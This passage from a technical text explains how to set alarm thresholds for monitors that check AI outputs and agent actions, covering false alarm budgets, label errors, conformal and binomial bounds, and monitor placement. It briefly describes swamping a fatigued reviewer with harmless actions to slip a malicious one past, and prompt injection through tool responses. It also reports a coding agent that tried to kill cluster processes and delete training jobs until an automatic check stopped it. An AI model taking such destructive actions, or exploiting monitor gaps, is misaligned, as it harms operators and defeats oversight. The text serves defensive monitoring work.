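The simplest limit on false alarms is review capacity. If staff can read 500 alarms a day in the service above, and the operator reserves 100 of those for real failures, 400 remain for false alarms. Dividing 400 by the 999,900 safe responses gives a false alarm budget of 0.04%, a twenty-fifth of the 1% in the example. A second automatic check before human review would allow a larger budget for the first alarm.

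Human review capacity is also a fair basis for comparing verifiers. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared verifiers on agents that report success when the task has failed. With the same amount of human review, simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these failures as the best language model judge.

Whether to buy more review capacity depends on how much harm a missed failure does. Suppose a review costs \$2. Reading all 10,089 alarms then costs about \$20,000, or \$224 for each failure caught. The extra failures caught by loosening the budget can cost far more than this average. If a budget of 0.1% already gave 80% power, going to 1% adds 8,999 false alarms and ten true ones, so each extra failure caught costs about \$1,800. The operator should loosen the budget only while catching the next failure is worth more than the reviews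 needed to find it.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the same trade-off for a single decision. Let $c_\ell$ be the cost of a review, $c_w$ the cost of a wrong output that nobody reviews, and $\hat p$ the probability that the output is right. A review costs $c_\ell$ for certain, while letting the output through costs $c_w(1-\hat p)$ on average. Review is therefore cheaper when

$$\hat p < 1-\frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

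If a review costs \$2 and an error costs \$2,000, the operator should review anything with less than a 99.9% chance of being right. The operator can't use this number directly as $\lambda$, because it is correct only if the probability is accurate and there is a single decision rather than one at every step. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, instead picked the threshold that did best on separate labelled data, and estimated the cost of review from reviewers' time and hourly pay.

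A false alarm budget based only on the penalties for each kind of error can require more reviewers than anyone could provide. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, scored 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge. He set the penalty for a false alarm at 1 and the penalty for allowing a forbidden action at 50. The policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to a person. This result depends heavily on the 50 to 1 ratio, which he chose himself, and assumes that the reviewer never tires.

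Turan then simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to 20%. When every action went to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best policy sent 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. An attacker could also exploit the fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. Under a policy that escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. Under a policy that escalated 26%, the attacker needed about 100. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it in people, so the percentages are only illustrative. Still, if a reviewer gets worse with volume, some false alarms will not only take up time but also make the reviewer less reliable on later actions.

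### Who supplies the labels

Some tasks come with known answers. In Schirmer and colleagues' mathematics experiments, OpenAI's o3-mini compared the model's answers with the known ones. This comparison takes little judgement, and most remaining mistakes probably occur when two forms of the same answer look different.

There is no answer key for harm, so Schirmer and colleagues used the attackers' own ratings for the Red Teaming data. The attackers were paid crowdworkers who rated their success from 0 to 4 after each conversation (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). The instructions let them decide what was harmful. Some asked how to make bombs or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether those workers knew enough to judge the replies.

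Three other people later rated 1,000 of the conversations. Agreement among all four raters was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Kappa rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to two classes, with 3 and 4 counting as success, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating. Testing a monitor against such labels therefore partly measures whether it agrees with one particular crowdworker.

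Automatic labellers are cheaper, but they disagree too. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them on 1,040 responses that one of the researchers had also labelled by hand. Agreement with the human labels ranged from a kappa of 0.81, for a GPT-4o judge with written criteria, to 0.21, for OpenAI's moderation classifier. All eight agreed on 928 responses, but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 that the researcher had labelled harmful, and the harmful examples are the ones that matter for power. The measured rate of harmful responses also depended on the cut-off. On one judge's scale from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as harmful, and 1.3% when only 5 did.

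A stronger model can also check existing labels. In *Protect* (2025), such a model changed about 21% of the original safety labels, mainly by clearing items wrongly marked as failures. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), people reread 84 responses on which a human label and an automatic verdict disagreed. They saw neither the label nor the verdict, and they reversed 18 of the human labels. Rereading only the disagreements saves work, but it misses every case where the label and the verdict were both wrong, and it can only move the labels closer to the automatic verdict.

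Some disagreement over labels is about values, and checking more will not remove it. Turan had a language model label his 125 actions in three roles. It labelled 87 of them safe as a pragmatic reviewer and 45 safe as a cautious one. An operator therefore has to write down which standard applies before labelling starts.

### What label errors do to the two error rates

Suppose a fraction $c$ of the examples labelled safe are really unsafe. The false alarm rate that the operator measures is then

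$$(1-c)\times\text{true false alarm rate} + c\times\text{power}.$$

Power is normally much higher than the false alarm rate, so the measured false alarm rate is too high. The operator lowers the threshold to bring the measured rate within budget, and the monitor then raises fewer false alarms than intended but misses more failures.

*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how large the loss can be. In the terms used here, safe scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and unsafe scores with mean −2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the false alarm budget is 5%. With correct labels, the threshold is −1.64 and power is 64%. If 15% of the "safe" examples are really unsafe, the threshold that appears to meet the budget is −2.52. At that threshold, the true false alarm rate is 0.6% and power is 30%.

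Errors in the other direction mostly affect power. If a fraction $m$ of the examples labelled unsafe are really safe, and the mistakes are random, the measured power is

$$(1-m)\times\text{power} + m\times\text{false alarm rate}.$$

With $m=20\%$, a monitor with 95% true power and a 5% false alarm rate would appear to have 77% power. Labelling errors could therefore explain some of the shortfall that Schirmer and colleagues found on the Red Teaming data, where measured power stayed below 80%.

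These errors are much worse for an operator who sets a budget for missed detections instead. A safe example wrongly labelled "unsafe" counts as a miss unless the monitor flags it. If 10% of the "unsafe" labels are wrong at random and the budget for misses is 5%, the monitor has to flag at least half of the mislabelled examples, and so about half of all safe outputs, even if it catches every real failure.

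When unsafe examples are rare, a few false alarms can make a large share of the unsafe set wrong. In Wan and colleagues' data, Llama Guard 3 missed 3 of the 48 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 20 of the 992 others. If it had been used to label the data, 31% of the examples in the unsafe set would have been wrong, compared with 0.3% in the safe set.

Random labelling mistakes also made thresholds too cautious in experiments with other kinds of error budget. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters false claims out of image descriptions, found that randomly reversing 5% of the labels raised the share of withheld output from 25% to 54%. The true error rate fell from 5.4% to 1.2%, although 10% was permitted. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in question answering, where the system answered only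 8.5% of questions when 10% of labels were reversed. Both studies describe this as graceful failure, which is fair if only the guarantee matters, but a monitor that flags nearly everything or almost nothing is still not useful.

Systematic labelling mistakes can push the true false alarm rate over the budget. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 34 responses by Llama 3 that the human had not counted as harmful, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. An operator who used this classifier to label examples would remove those refusals from the safe set. If the verifier also gives them low scores, the remaining safe examples will score higher overall than safe responses in real traffic. The operator will then set the threshold too high and get more false alarms than the budget allows.

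Yao and colleagues propose a correction that estimates the gap between the measured and true false alarm rates and subtracts it. The operator has to estimate how many labels are wrong, and the estimate must err on the low side, because overstating the errors loosens the threshold too much. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) presents a newer method that estimates what it needs from the noisy data, but its guarantee holds only as the sample grows large. Both methods assume that labelling mistakes depend only on an example's true class, so neither would fix the problem with the refusals.

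### Which examples to collect

Schirmer and colleagues assume that the calibration examples and the future outputs are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. In practice, one can come close to this by sampling at random from the traffic the monitor will run on, and sampling again if that traffic changes. The safe conversations in the Red Teaming data are mostly failed attacks. A verifier probably scores them as more suspicious than ordinary chat, so a threshold set on them would be a poor guide to the false alarm rate among ordinary users.

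The examples also have to be independent of one another. About 80% of the red-team attacks came from roughly 50 of some 300 workers, and some workers reused a template, changing a word or two each time. The 38,961 conversations therefore hold less information than the same number of independent ones would. If an operator splits such data at random, near-copies end up on both sides of the split. Gao found that 207 of the 969 distinct requests in one public test set were also in its official training set. Splitting by worker, user or task avoids this, though it can leave few units. One of Gao's data sets had only 23 independent safe task templates for calibration, too few to support even a 10% false alarm budget.

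The calibration set should exclude any examples used to train the verifier. A verifier usually separates its training examples better than new ones, so the safe ones score higher than new safe outputs would. An operator who calibrated on them would set the threshold too high and then see more false alarms in use than the budget allows.

Setting a threshold to meet a false alarm budget requires only safe examples, because unsafe ones don't affect the false alarm rate. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) sets an agent alarm for a fixed false alarm budget using only healthy runs. Safe examples are easy to collect when failures are rare. If 1 response in 10,000 is unsafe, a random sample of traffic is almost entirely safe, and the operator could treat all of it as safe with little error unless the budget is close to 0.01%.

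Setting a threshold to meet a missed detection budget requires labelled unsafe examples. The number in a sample depends on the generator. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems, so 1,000 of its solutions include about 100 wrong ones, while 1,000 by Mistral-7B include about 740. In the million-response service, finding 100 unsafe responses would mean labelling a whole day's traffic. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem with faulty code. Two thousand runs of a model typically contained no failures, and measuring the failure rates of two models directly took a few hundred thousand runs.

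Operators therefore usually get unsafe examples from deliberate attacks and safe ones from ordinary traffic. Mixing sources is valid because each error rate uses only one class, but the measured power then applies to failures like those the attackers produced. Taking unsafe examples from past alarms is worse, because the monitor caught all of them and its measured power would be 100% no matter how many failures it had missed. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, OpenAI's monitor for its internal agents passes only suspicious interactions to people, and OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic. A random sample of outputs that raised no alarm would give an unbiased estimate, but it would have to be very large if only 1 output in 10,000 is a failure.

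## Setting the threshold from labelled examples

Raising an alarm whenever the verifier's score falls below 0.01 can far exceed a false alarm budget of 1%, even when the score is an accurate probability that the output is safe. Sadhuka and colleagues show this with a verifier that gives only two scores. In their example, 99% of outputs score 0.005 and the other 1% score 0.5. The scores are well calibrated, so 0.5% of the first group and half of the second are safe. Among 100,000 outputs, that makes 495 safe outputs in the first group and 500 in the second. The threshold flags the whole first group, so it raises false alarms on 495 of the 995 safe outputs, or about 50%.

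| Score | Outputs | Safe outputs | Alarm at a threshold of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 99,000 | 495 | yes |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | no |

The monitor flags 495 of the 995 safe outputs. Its false alarm rate is therefore 49.7%, about fifty times the budget.

The budget limits the chance that a safe output gets a low score, whereas a calibrated score gives the chance that an output with that score is safe. The shortcut keeps the share of alarms that are false below 1% (0.5% here). But almost all outputs in the example are unsafe, so those false alarms include half of the few safe outputs.

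When failures are rare, the shortcut errs in the other direction. Take the service with 1 unsafe response in 10,000, and suppose the monitor checks a calibrated score only once, at the end. At least 99% of the flagged responses are then unsafe, so the monitor can flag at most about 101 responses in a million, of which only about one is safe. The false alarm rate is about 0.0001%, a ten-thousandth of the false alarm budget. The operator therefore misses the failures that a looser threshold could have caught within that budget.

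Sadhuka and colleagues recalibrated their verifiers' probability scores with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve that maps the scores to the true outcomes. Monitors that used the budget as the threshold on the recalibrated scores still exceeded the budget. An operator instead has to set the threshold from the scores of outputs known to be safe.

### The plain empirical rate

The four procedures below all start in the same way. The operator takes the $n$ safe outputs in the calibration set, records the lowest score of each, and sorts these from lowest to highest:

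$$z_{(1)} \le z_{(2)} \le \cdots \le z_{(n)}.$$

The alarm flags outputs that score strictly below the threshold. If no scores are tied, setting $\lambda = z_{(k+1)}$ flags exactly $k$ of the $n$ outputs. The procedures differ only in how large a $k$ they allow. The running example has 100 safe outputs and a false alarm budget $\alpha$ of 5%.

The plainest procedure takes the largest $k$ for which

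$$\frac{k}{n} \le \alpha.$$

In the example $k$ is 5, and the threshold is the sixth-lowest score.

Setting the threshold from labelled examples works well when the calibration set is large. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), a comparison of safety classifiers, set each threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless user messages. If 100 of 10,000 independent examples raise an alarm, the true rate is below 1.2% with 95% confidence. Sampling error was therefore small, but the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless messages from a different collection.

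With fewer examples, a threshold set from the plain rate often exceeds the budget. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 examples each. About half of the examples in each set belonged to the class whose error rate they wanted to keep below 5%. Only about half of the thresholds set from the plain rate met that limit on the full population. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

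### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control adds a small correction for the output that the monitor hasn't seen yet. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for many kinds of error, and Schirmer and colleagues applied it to threshold alarms. If $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the false alarm rate measured on the calibration set, the operator takes the largest $\lambda$ for which

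$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

Since $\hat R(\lambda) = k/n$, this simplifies to

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The formula counts the next safe output as a false alarm in advance. In the example, $k+1$ can be at most $0.05 \times 101 = 5.05$, so $k$ is 4 and the threshold is the fifth-lowest score.

This works because, if the outputs are exchangeable, the next safe output is equally likely to take any of the 101 places when it and the 100 calibration outputs are sorted by their lowest scores. It raises a false alarm only if it takes one of the first five places, which has a probability of 5/101, or 4.95%. With the plain empirical rate, any of the first six places would raise a false alarm, and the probability would be 5.94%, which is over the budget.

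The argument holds whatever the quality of the verifier or the distribution of its scores, but the error must be one that can only move one way as the threshold rises. False alarms meet this condition because raising the threshold never removes one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can fail by almost any amount when the condition doesn't hold. An operator therefore can't use the formula to limit the share of alarms that are false, because that share may rise or fall as the threshold rises.

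The 4.95% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the rate from a single calibration set follows a beta distribution if the scores are continuous and the examples independent. In the example, the distribution's parameters are 5 and 96, so 90% of calibration sets give an actual false alarm rate between 2.0% and 8.9%, and 44% give a rate over 5%.

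Angelopoulos and colleagues' experiments show the same spread. In one, they used 1,000 medical images for calibration, to limit the average share of polyp pixels that a model missed to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many of the splits must have exceeded the limit. Some of the spread comes from the limited number of test images.

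### The exact binomial bound

An operator who will set one threshold and keep it for months may want confidence in that particular threshold. Let $\delta$ be the accepted chance that the calibration set yields a threshold whose true false alarm rate is over the budget. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 5%. The exact binomial procedure takes the largest $k$ for which

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, \alpha^{j} (1-\alpha)^{n-j} \;\le\; \delta.$$

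The left side is the probability that at most $k$ of $n$ independent safe outputs raise an alarm when each does so with probability $\alpha$.

The proof takes three steps, and it is simplest for continuous scores.

1. Let $q$ be the ideal threshold, at which exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of all safe outputs raise an alarm. The operator doesn't know $q$.
2. The chosen threshold $z_{(k+1)}$ breaks the budget only if it is higher than $q$. That happens only if at most $k$ of the calibration outputs scored below $q$.
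3. Each calibration output scores below $q$ with probability $\alpha$. The chance of at most $k$ such outputs is the sum above, which the procedure keeps at or below $\delta$.

For 100 outputs and a 5% budget, the sums are:

| $k$ | Chance of exactly $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.95^{100} = 0.6\%$ | 0.6% |
| 1 | $100 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{99} = 3.1\%$ | 3.7% |
| 2 | $4{,}950 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95^{98} = 8.1\%$ | 11.8% |

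Only the first two totals are within 5%, so $k$ is 1 and the threshold is the second-lowest score.

Gao points out that this stronger guarantee requires the examples to be independent, not just exchangeable. Near-copies, such as the reworded templates in the Red Teaming data, are not independent.

The bound still holds with ties as long as a score equal to the threshold raises no alarm, but ties make it stricter than necessary. This may explain one of the HotpotQA results above, where Sadhuka and colleagues' simple threshold had a false alarm rate of only 12% under a budget of 40%. They set that threshold with this procedure, and the verifier wrote its probabilities as text, so many ties are likely.

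The procedure is much older than language models. In the 1930s, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson based their theory of hypothesis testing on the idea of fixing the rate of one kind of error and making the other as rare as possible. In 1941, Samuel Wilks published sample sizes for a closely related problem, setting tolerance limits. Tong and colleagues turned the idea into a general rule for classifiers that produce a score. Later work on this rule, including *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018), notes that the amount of data used to train the scoring model affects how many failures the classifier misses, but not whether the guarantee holds.

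### The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound

Schirmer and colleagues also tested a threshold with a high-confidence guarantee, but they used a different bound. It comes from Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, and combines two inequalities named after Wassily Hoeffding and Vidmantas Bentkus. With $t = k/n$, the operator takes the largest $k$ for which

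$$\min\left\{\, e^{-n\,h(t,\alpha)},\;\; e \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, \alpha^{j} (1-\alpha)^{n-j} \right\} \le \delta,$$

where

$$h(t,\alpha) = t \log\frac{t}{\alpha} + (1-t)\log\frac{1-t}{1-\alpha}$$

and $e$ is about 2.718. Each of the two terms is an upper limit on the chance of measuring an average error of $t$ or less when the true average is $\alpha$. The operator can use whichever is smaller.

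With no false alarms in the calibration set, the first term is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, which is acceptable. With one false alarm, $h(0.01, 0.05)$ is 0.0247, so the first term is $e^{-2.47}$, or 8.4%. The second term is 2.718 times the 3.7% from the table above, or 10.1%. Both are over 5%, so $k$ is 0 and the threshold is the lowest score of any safe output in the calibration set.

The bound is stricter because it works for any error measured on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the fraction of an image that a model gets wrong. A false alarm either happens or it doesn't, and for errors of this kind Bates and colleagues advise always using the exact binomial bound, which is more precise. Schirmer and colleagues' high-confidence monitor was therefore somewhat stricter than its guarantee required. An operator who copies their design can use the exact bound instead and gain some power while keeping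 the same guarantee.

Simpler bounds are much looser. The most basic form of Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the measured false alarm rate. For 100 examples and 95% confidence, this margin is 12.2 percentage points, so no threshold could meet a 5% budget. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proposes a similar margin, which would be 13.6 points here. Unlike Hoeffding's, this margin holds for all thresholds at once, so an operator with thousands of examples could look at the results before choosing a budget.

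### The four procedures side by side

The next table compares the results for 100 safe outputs and a 5% budget, assuming independent examples and no ties. The average false alarm rate is $(k+1)/(n+1)$, by the same ranking argument as for conformal risk control. The last column gives the power at that average rate for Yao and colleagues' example verifier, whose safe and unsafe scores are normally distributed with means two standard deviations apart.

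| Procedure | False alarms allowed among the 100 | Average true false alarm rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | Power at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain empirical rate | 5 | 5.9% | 62% | 67% |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 5.0% | 44% | 64% |
| Exact binomial bound | 1 | 2.0% | 3.7% | 48% |
| Hoeffding-Bentkus bound | 0 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 37% |

With so little data, requiring high confidence greatly reduces power. Moving from conformal risk control to the exact bound lowers power by 16 percentage points, and moving to the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound lowers it by another 11. The gap shrinks with more examples. With 1,000 safe outputs, the four procedures allow 50, 49, 38 and 35 false alarms.

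Conformal risk control suits an operator who often resets thresholds on fresh data or runs many separate monitors, because the high and low rates then average out. The exact binomial bound is better for a single threshold that will stay in place for a long time. An operator with a small calibration set has little reason to use the plain rate, since conformal risk control is just as easy to compute.

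### How many safe examples are enough

The strictest choice that the exact procedure can make is to allow no false alarms in the calibration set. The sum then has only one term, $(1-\alpha)^n$. If even that is larger than $\delta$, no score in the calibration set can serve as the threshold. A valid threshold therefore requires

$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\log(1-\alpha)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

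$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

For a 5% budget at 95% confidence, the right side is $2.996/0.0513 = 58.4$, so the operator needs 59 safe outputs. For a 1% budget, it is $2.996/0.01005 = 298.1$, so the operator needs 299. The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound requires the same minimum number of safe outputs, because its first term equals $(1-\alpha)^n$ when there are no false alarms. Conformal risk control needs only $1/\alpha - 1$ examples.

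| False alarm budget | Minimum for 95% confidence | Minimum for conformal risk control |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |
| 0.04% | 7,488 | 2,499 |

The middle column is approximately 3 divided by the budget. The last row uses the budget that follows from a review capacity of 400 false alarms a day. The table shows why Gao's 23 independent safe templates were too few for a 10% budget.

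These are minimums, and a larger set is much better. With exactly 59 examples, a single output determines the threshold. If that output is unsafe but labelled safe, the threshold may be so low that the monitor almost never raises an alarm. With at least 93 examples, the procedure can allow one false alarm among them, and with at least 124 it can allow two.

The best option for an operator with too few examples is usually to collect more. Tong and colleagues suggest accepting a larger budget or lower confidence instead. With 40 safe outputs, for example, the lowest score supports a budget of 7.2% at 95% confidence, or 5% at 87% confidence. Conformal risk control would also give a threshold for a 5% budget, but with its weaker guarantee. Splitting the 40 outputs into their steps doesn't help, because steps from the same output aren't independent.

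If there are too few safe outputs to set a threshold, Sadhuka and colleagues' procedure never raises an alarm. They also show how to turn a high-confidence guarantee into one on the average rate, by choosing $\alpha$ and $\delta$ so that their sum is at most the budget. In their experiments, they gave nine tenths of the budget to $\alpha$ and one tenth to $\delta$. With a budget of 5%, that split requires at least 116 safe outputs, so an operator with only 100 would have a monitor that never raises an alarm.

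Never raising an alarm stays within the false alarm budget, but it is a dangerous default for a safety device. Gao treats this case as a refusal to set a threshold and does not count the resulting false alarm rate of zero as a success. An operator could send a random sample of outputs to reviewers until there are enough labelled examples, or run a provisional threshold without claiming a guarantee for it.

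### Limiting missed detections instead

For some uses, a missed failure is so harmful that the operator would rather limit missed detections and accept whatever false alarms follow. Schirmer and colleagues show that the same procedures work with the unsafe outputs in the calibration set. Let $n_0$ be the number of unsafe outputs, $\beta$ the budget for missed detections, and $k$ the number of these outputs that the monitor may miss. Conformal risk control then requires

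$$\frac{k+1}{n_0+1} \le \beta,$$

and the exact binomial bound changes in the same way. With 100 unsafe outputs and a 5% budget, the monitor may again miss four or one of them. Raising the threshold now reduces the error, so the operator takes the smallest valid threshold instead of the largest.

If the operator sorts the unsafe outputs from highest minimum score to lowest, the threshold has to be slightly above the score in position $k+1$, because a score equal to the threshold raises no alarm. Software can lose this small gap. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a study of alarms for AI agents, describes a similar gap that disappeared when the code compared scores at a lower numerical precision. Tied scores then fell on the wrong side of the threshold, and the false alarm rate was too high in several runs.

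The minimum sample sizes are also the same, but they now apply to unsafe outputs. In the service with 1 failure in 10,000 responses, finding 59 unsafe outputs would require labelling about 590,000 responses.

Limiting missed detections can cause a very large number of false alarms. In the example with two normal distributions, limiting false alarms to 5% makes the monitor miss 36% of failures. The example is symmetric, so limiting missed detections to 5% gives a false alarm rate of 36%. At that rate, the service with a million responses a day would have about 361,000 false alarms a day while catching 95 of the 100 unsafe responses. If the operator has only 100 unsafe examples and wants 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 5% of failures, the threshold has to be higher still, and the false alarm rate is typically about 52%.

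Schirmer and colleagues found the same pattern on mathematics problems. Missed detections stayed within the budget, but the false alarm rate was high when that budget was small. It was higher for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for Mistral-7B. They note that Claude produces more safe outputs, but that alone can't explain the difference, because the false alarm rate is the share of safe outputs that are flagged. A more likely reason is that a strong model's wrong solutions look more like correct ones. Claude also makes fewer mistakes, so calibration probably had fewer unsafe examples, and the procedures are stricter with less data.

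Sometimes a better prompt for the verifier is enough to reduce both errors. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a method that searches for prompts for a general-purpose model. It keeps only those whose missed-attack rate is below a limit with high confidence, and among these it prioritizes the ones that let the most harmless requests through.

An operator can also limit both false alarms and missed detections. The false alarm budget gives the highest acceptable threshold, and the missed detection budget gives the lowest. If each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, any threshold between them meets both budgets with at least 95% confidence. Often the lowest acceptable threshold is above the highest, so no threshold satisfies both limits. If the scores of safe and unsafe outputs are normally distributed with equal spread, their means must be at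 least 3.3 standard deviations apart to keep both true error rates at 5%.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses two limits of this kind for robots, and sets no threshold if none passes both tests. It counts an alarm after the failure as a miss. The operator of a language model could limit detection delay in the same way, for instance by counting every alarm in the second half of an output as a miss.

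#### Whether sequential tests can limit missed detections

A sequential test, such as Sadhuka and colleagues' e-valuator, raises an alarm when the evidence accumulated over several steps is strong enough. Schirmer and colleagues write that such tests can limit only false alarms and give no guarantee on power, so they left e-valuator out of their experiment on missed detections. Sadhuka and colleagues disagree in a footnote, saying that a user could swap the two hypotheses and apply the same techniques.

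In e-valuator's usual form, the test assumes that the output is correct and raises an alarm if there is strong evidence against this. After the swap, it assumes that the output is wrong and clears it if there is strong evidence that it is correct. The guarantee then limits how often the test clears a wrong output, so the missed detection rate stays within the budget if the operator flags every output that the test doesn't clear. The swapped test can clear an output early, but the operator can't flag one until it is complete, because the test might still clear it at the last step.

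The operator can keep the early alarms by leaving the test as it is and choosing its alarm limit from the unsafe calibration outputs, exactly as for plain scores. Sadhuka and colleagues' proof of their threshold procedure holds for any sequence of numbers computed from the scores, and the same reasoning applies to unsafe outputs. Schirmer and colleagues' claim is therefore right about e-valuator in its published form but too strong for sequential tests in general.

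### What the guarantees leave out

A guarantee on the overall false alarm rate doesn't protect every group of users. Suppose 10% of safe outputs are in a language that the verifier handles badly. If the monitor flags 41% of those and 1% of the rest, the overall rate is exactly 5%. Limiting each group's false alarm rate to 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 safe outputs per group, or 590 for ten groups. To be 95% confident that all ten limits hold at once, the operator can allow each one a 0.5% chance of failure, which raises the minimum to 104 per group. Several task groups in Gao's agent data were too small for separate limits.

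The overall false alarm rate is also an average, and the risk for an individual output can be much higher or lower. A nurse who asks about dangerous drug doses may get a false alarm nearly every time, while most other users never see one.

The guarantees also assume that the operator sets the threshold once for one fixed verifier. If the operator calibrates ten verifiers on the same examples and keeps the one that looks best, there are ten chances for a threshold to look acceptable by luck. The simplest remedy is to choose the verifier on separate data. The operator can instead divide $\delta$ by the number of verifiers, as with the ten groups.

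Limiting false alarms does not guarantee that a monitor will catch failures. *PrefixGuard* set thresholds for a 10% false alarm budget in 48 runs, and in 25 of them the monitor never raised an alarm on the test data. The monitor sorted unfinished agent tasks into a small number of risk levels. Successful tasks reached the highest level so often that raising an alarm there would have exceeded the budget, so the threshold had to be set above that level, where no task could trigger it. The method worked well on one of the four sets of agent tasks, where one version caught 84% of failures with a 9% false alarm rate. On two others, no version caught more than about a third of failures, and on the fourth, none of the 12 runs raised an alarm.

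## Where the monitor runs and what an alarm does

The benefit of an alarm depends on when the verifier scores the output and on what the operator does after the alarm. A monitor that flags 90% of unsafe responses could still prevent no harm if users read each response before its alarm.

### Places for a monitor

| What the verifier checks | What has happened by the time of an alarm | Added delay |
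|---|---|---|
| The finished response, before release | The user has seen nothing | The user waits for the whole response and one check |
| Streamed text, held back until it passes | The user has seen the earlier pieces, which passed | The user waits for the first piece and one check |
| Streamed text, shown at once | The user has seen the unsafe piece and whatever followed it during the check | None |
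| The conversation, between turns | The user has seen every reply so far | None, if the check ends before the user's next message |
| An agent's tool call, before it runs | Earlier actions have taken effect, but this one has not | One check per action |

Checking the finished response gives the verifier the most text to judge. It also produces only one score per response, so long responses have no extra chances to raise a false alarm. But the user sees nothing until the response is complete, which takes four seconds for 160 tokens at 40 tokens per second.

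A check between turns can run while the user reads the reply and types the next message. It suits attacks that build up over several messages, like those in the Red Teaming data, where Schirmer and colleagues scored the conversation at each turn. The alarm comes too late if the first reply contains all the harm.

An agent's tool calls need to be checked before they run, because they can do damage without anyone reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a session in which the company's coding agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster. The agent had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. An alarm a minute later would have come too late to prevent the damage.

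A tool's response can also be dangerous, since a web page or file may contain instructions meant to hijack the agent. Microsoft therefore lets customers of Foundry, its service for building on language models, check the user's message, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. Each check adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds, according to Microsoft. Checking before and after each of 20 tool calls would therefore add about two to four seconds.

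Placement also affects the threshold, because it determines how many scores each output gets. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), a reference page from Amazon's cloud business, the AWS agent service checks a response every 50 characters by default, so a 1,000-character response gets 20 checks. With an interval of 200 characters it gets five, which means fewer false alarms and less power at the same threshold. An operator who changes the interval has to set the threshold again.

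### Buffering streamed text

A buffer lets an operator stream a response without showing any unchecked text. In SentGuard, the sentence-level system by Yu and colleagues, the generator writes into a hidden buffer. At the end of each chunk, roughly a sentence, the verifier checks the response so far while the generator continues with the next chunk. If the text passes, the chunk goes to the user. If it doesn't, generation stops, and the user never sees the flagged chunk or anything written during the check.

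Let $g$ be the time to generate a chunk, $c$ the time to check it and $N$ the number of chunks. An operator who pauses the generator for every check adds a delay of $Nc$. Running the checks alongside generation adds only

$$c + (N-1)\max(0,\; c-g).$$

The first $c$ is the final check, which can't overlap with generation because generation has finished. The other term is zero as long as the verifier keeps up with the generator.

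Yu and colleagues estimated these delays by replaying test responses, which had an average of 16 chunks of about 10 tokens. A check took 36 milliseconds on average, so pausing generation for each one added 576 milliseconds per response. Running the checks during generation added 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens per second, where a chunk takes at least 62.5 milliseconds to generate. At 320 tokens per second, a chunk takes only 31 milliseconds, so the verifier falls behind. The formula gives a delay of 107 milliseconds at that speed, and the replay gave 102.5 milliseconds. Checks could take longer in a live service where many responses share one verifier.

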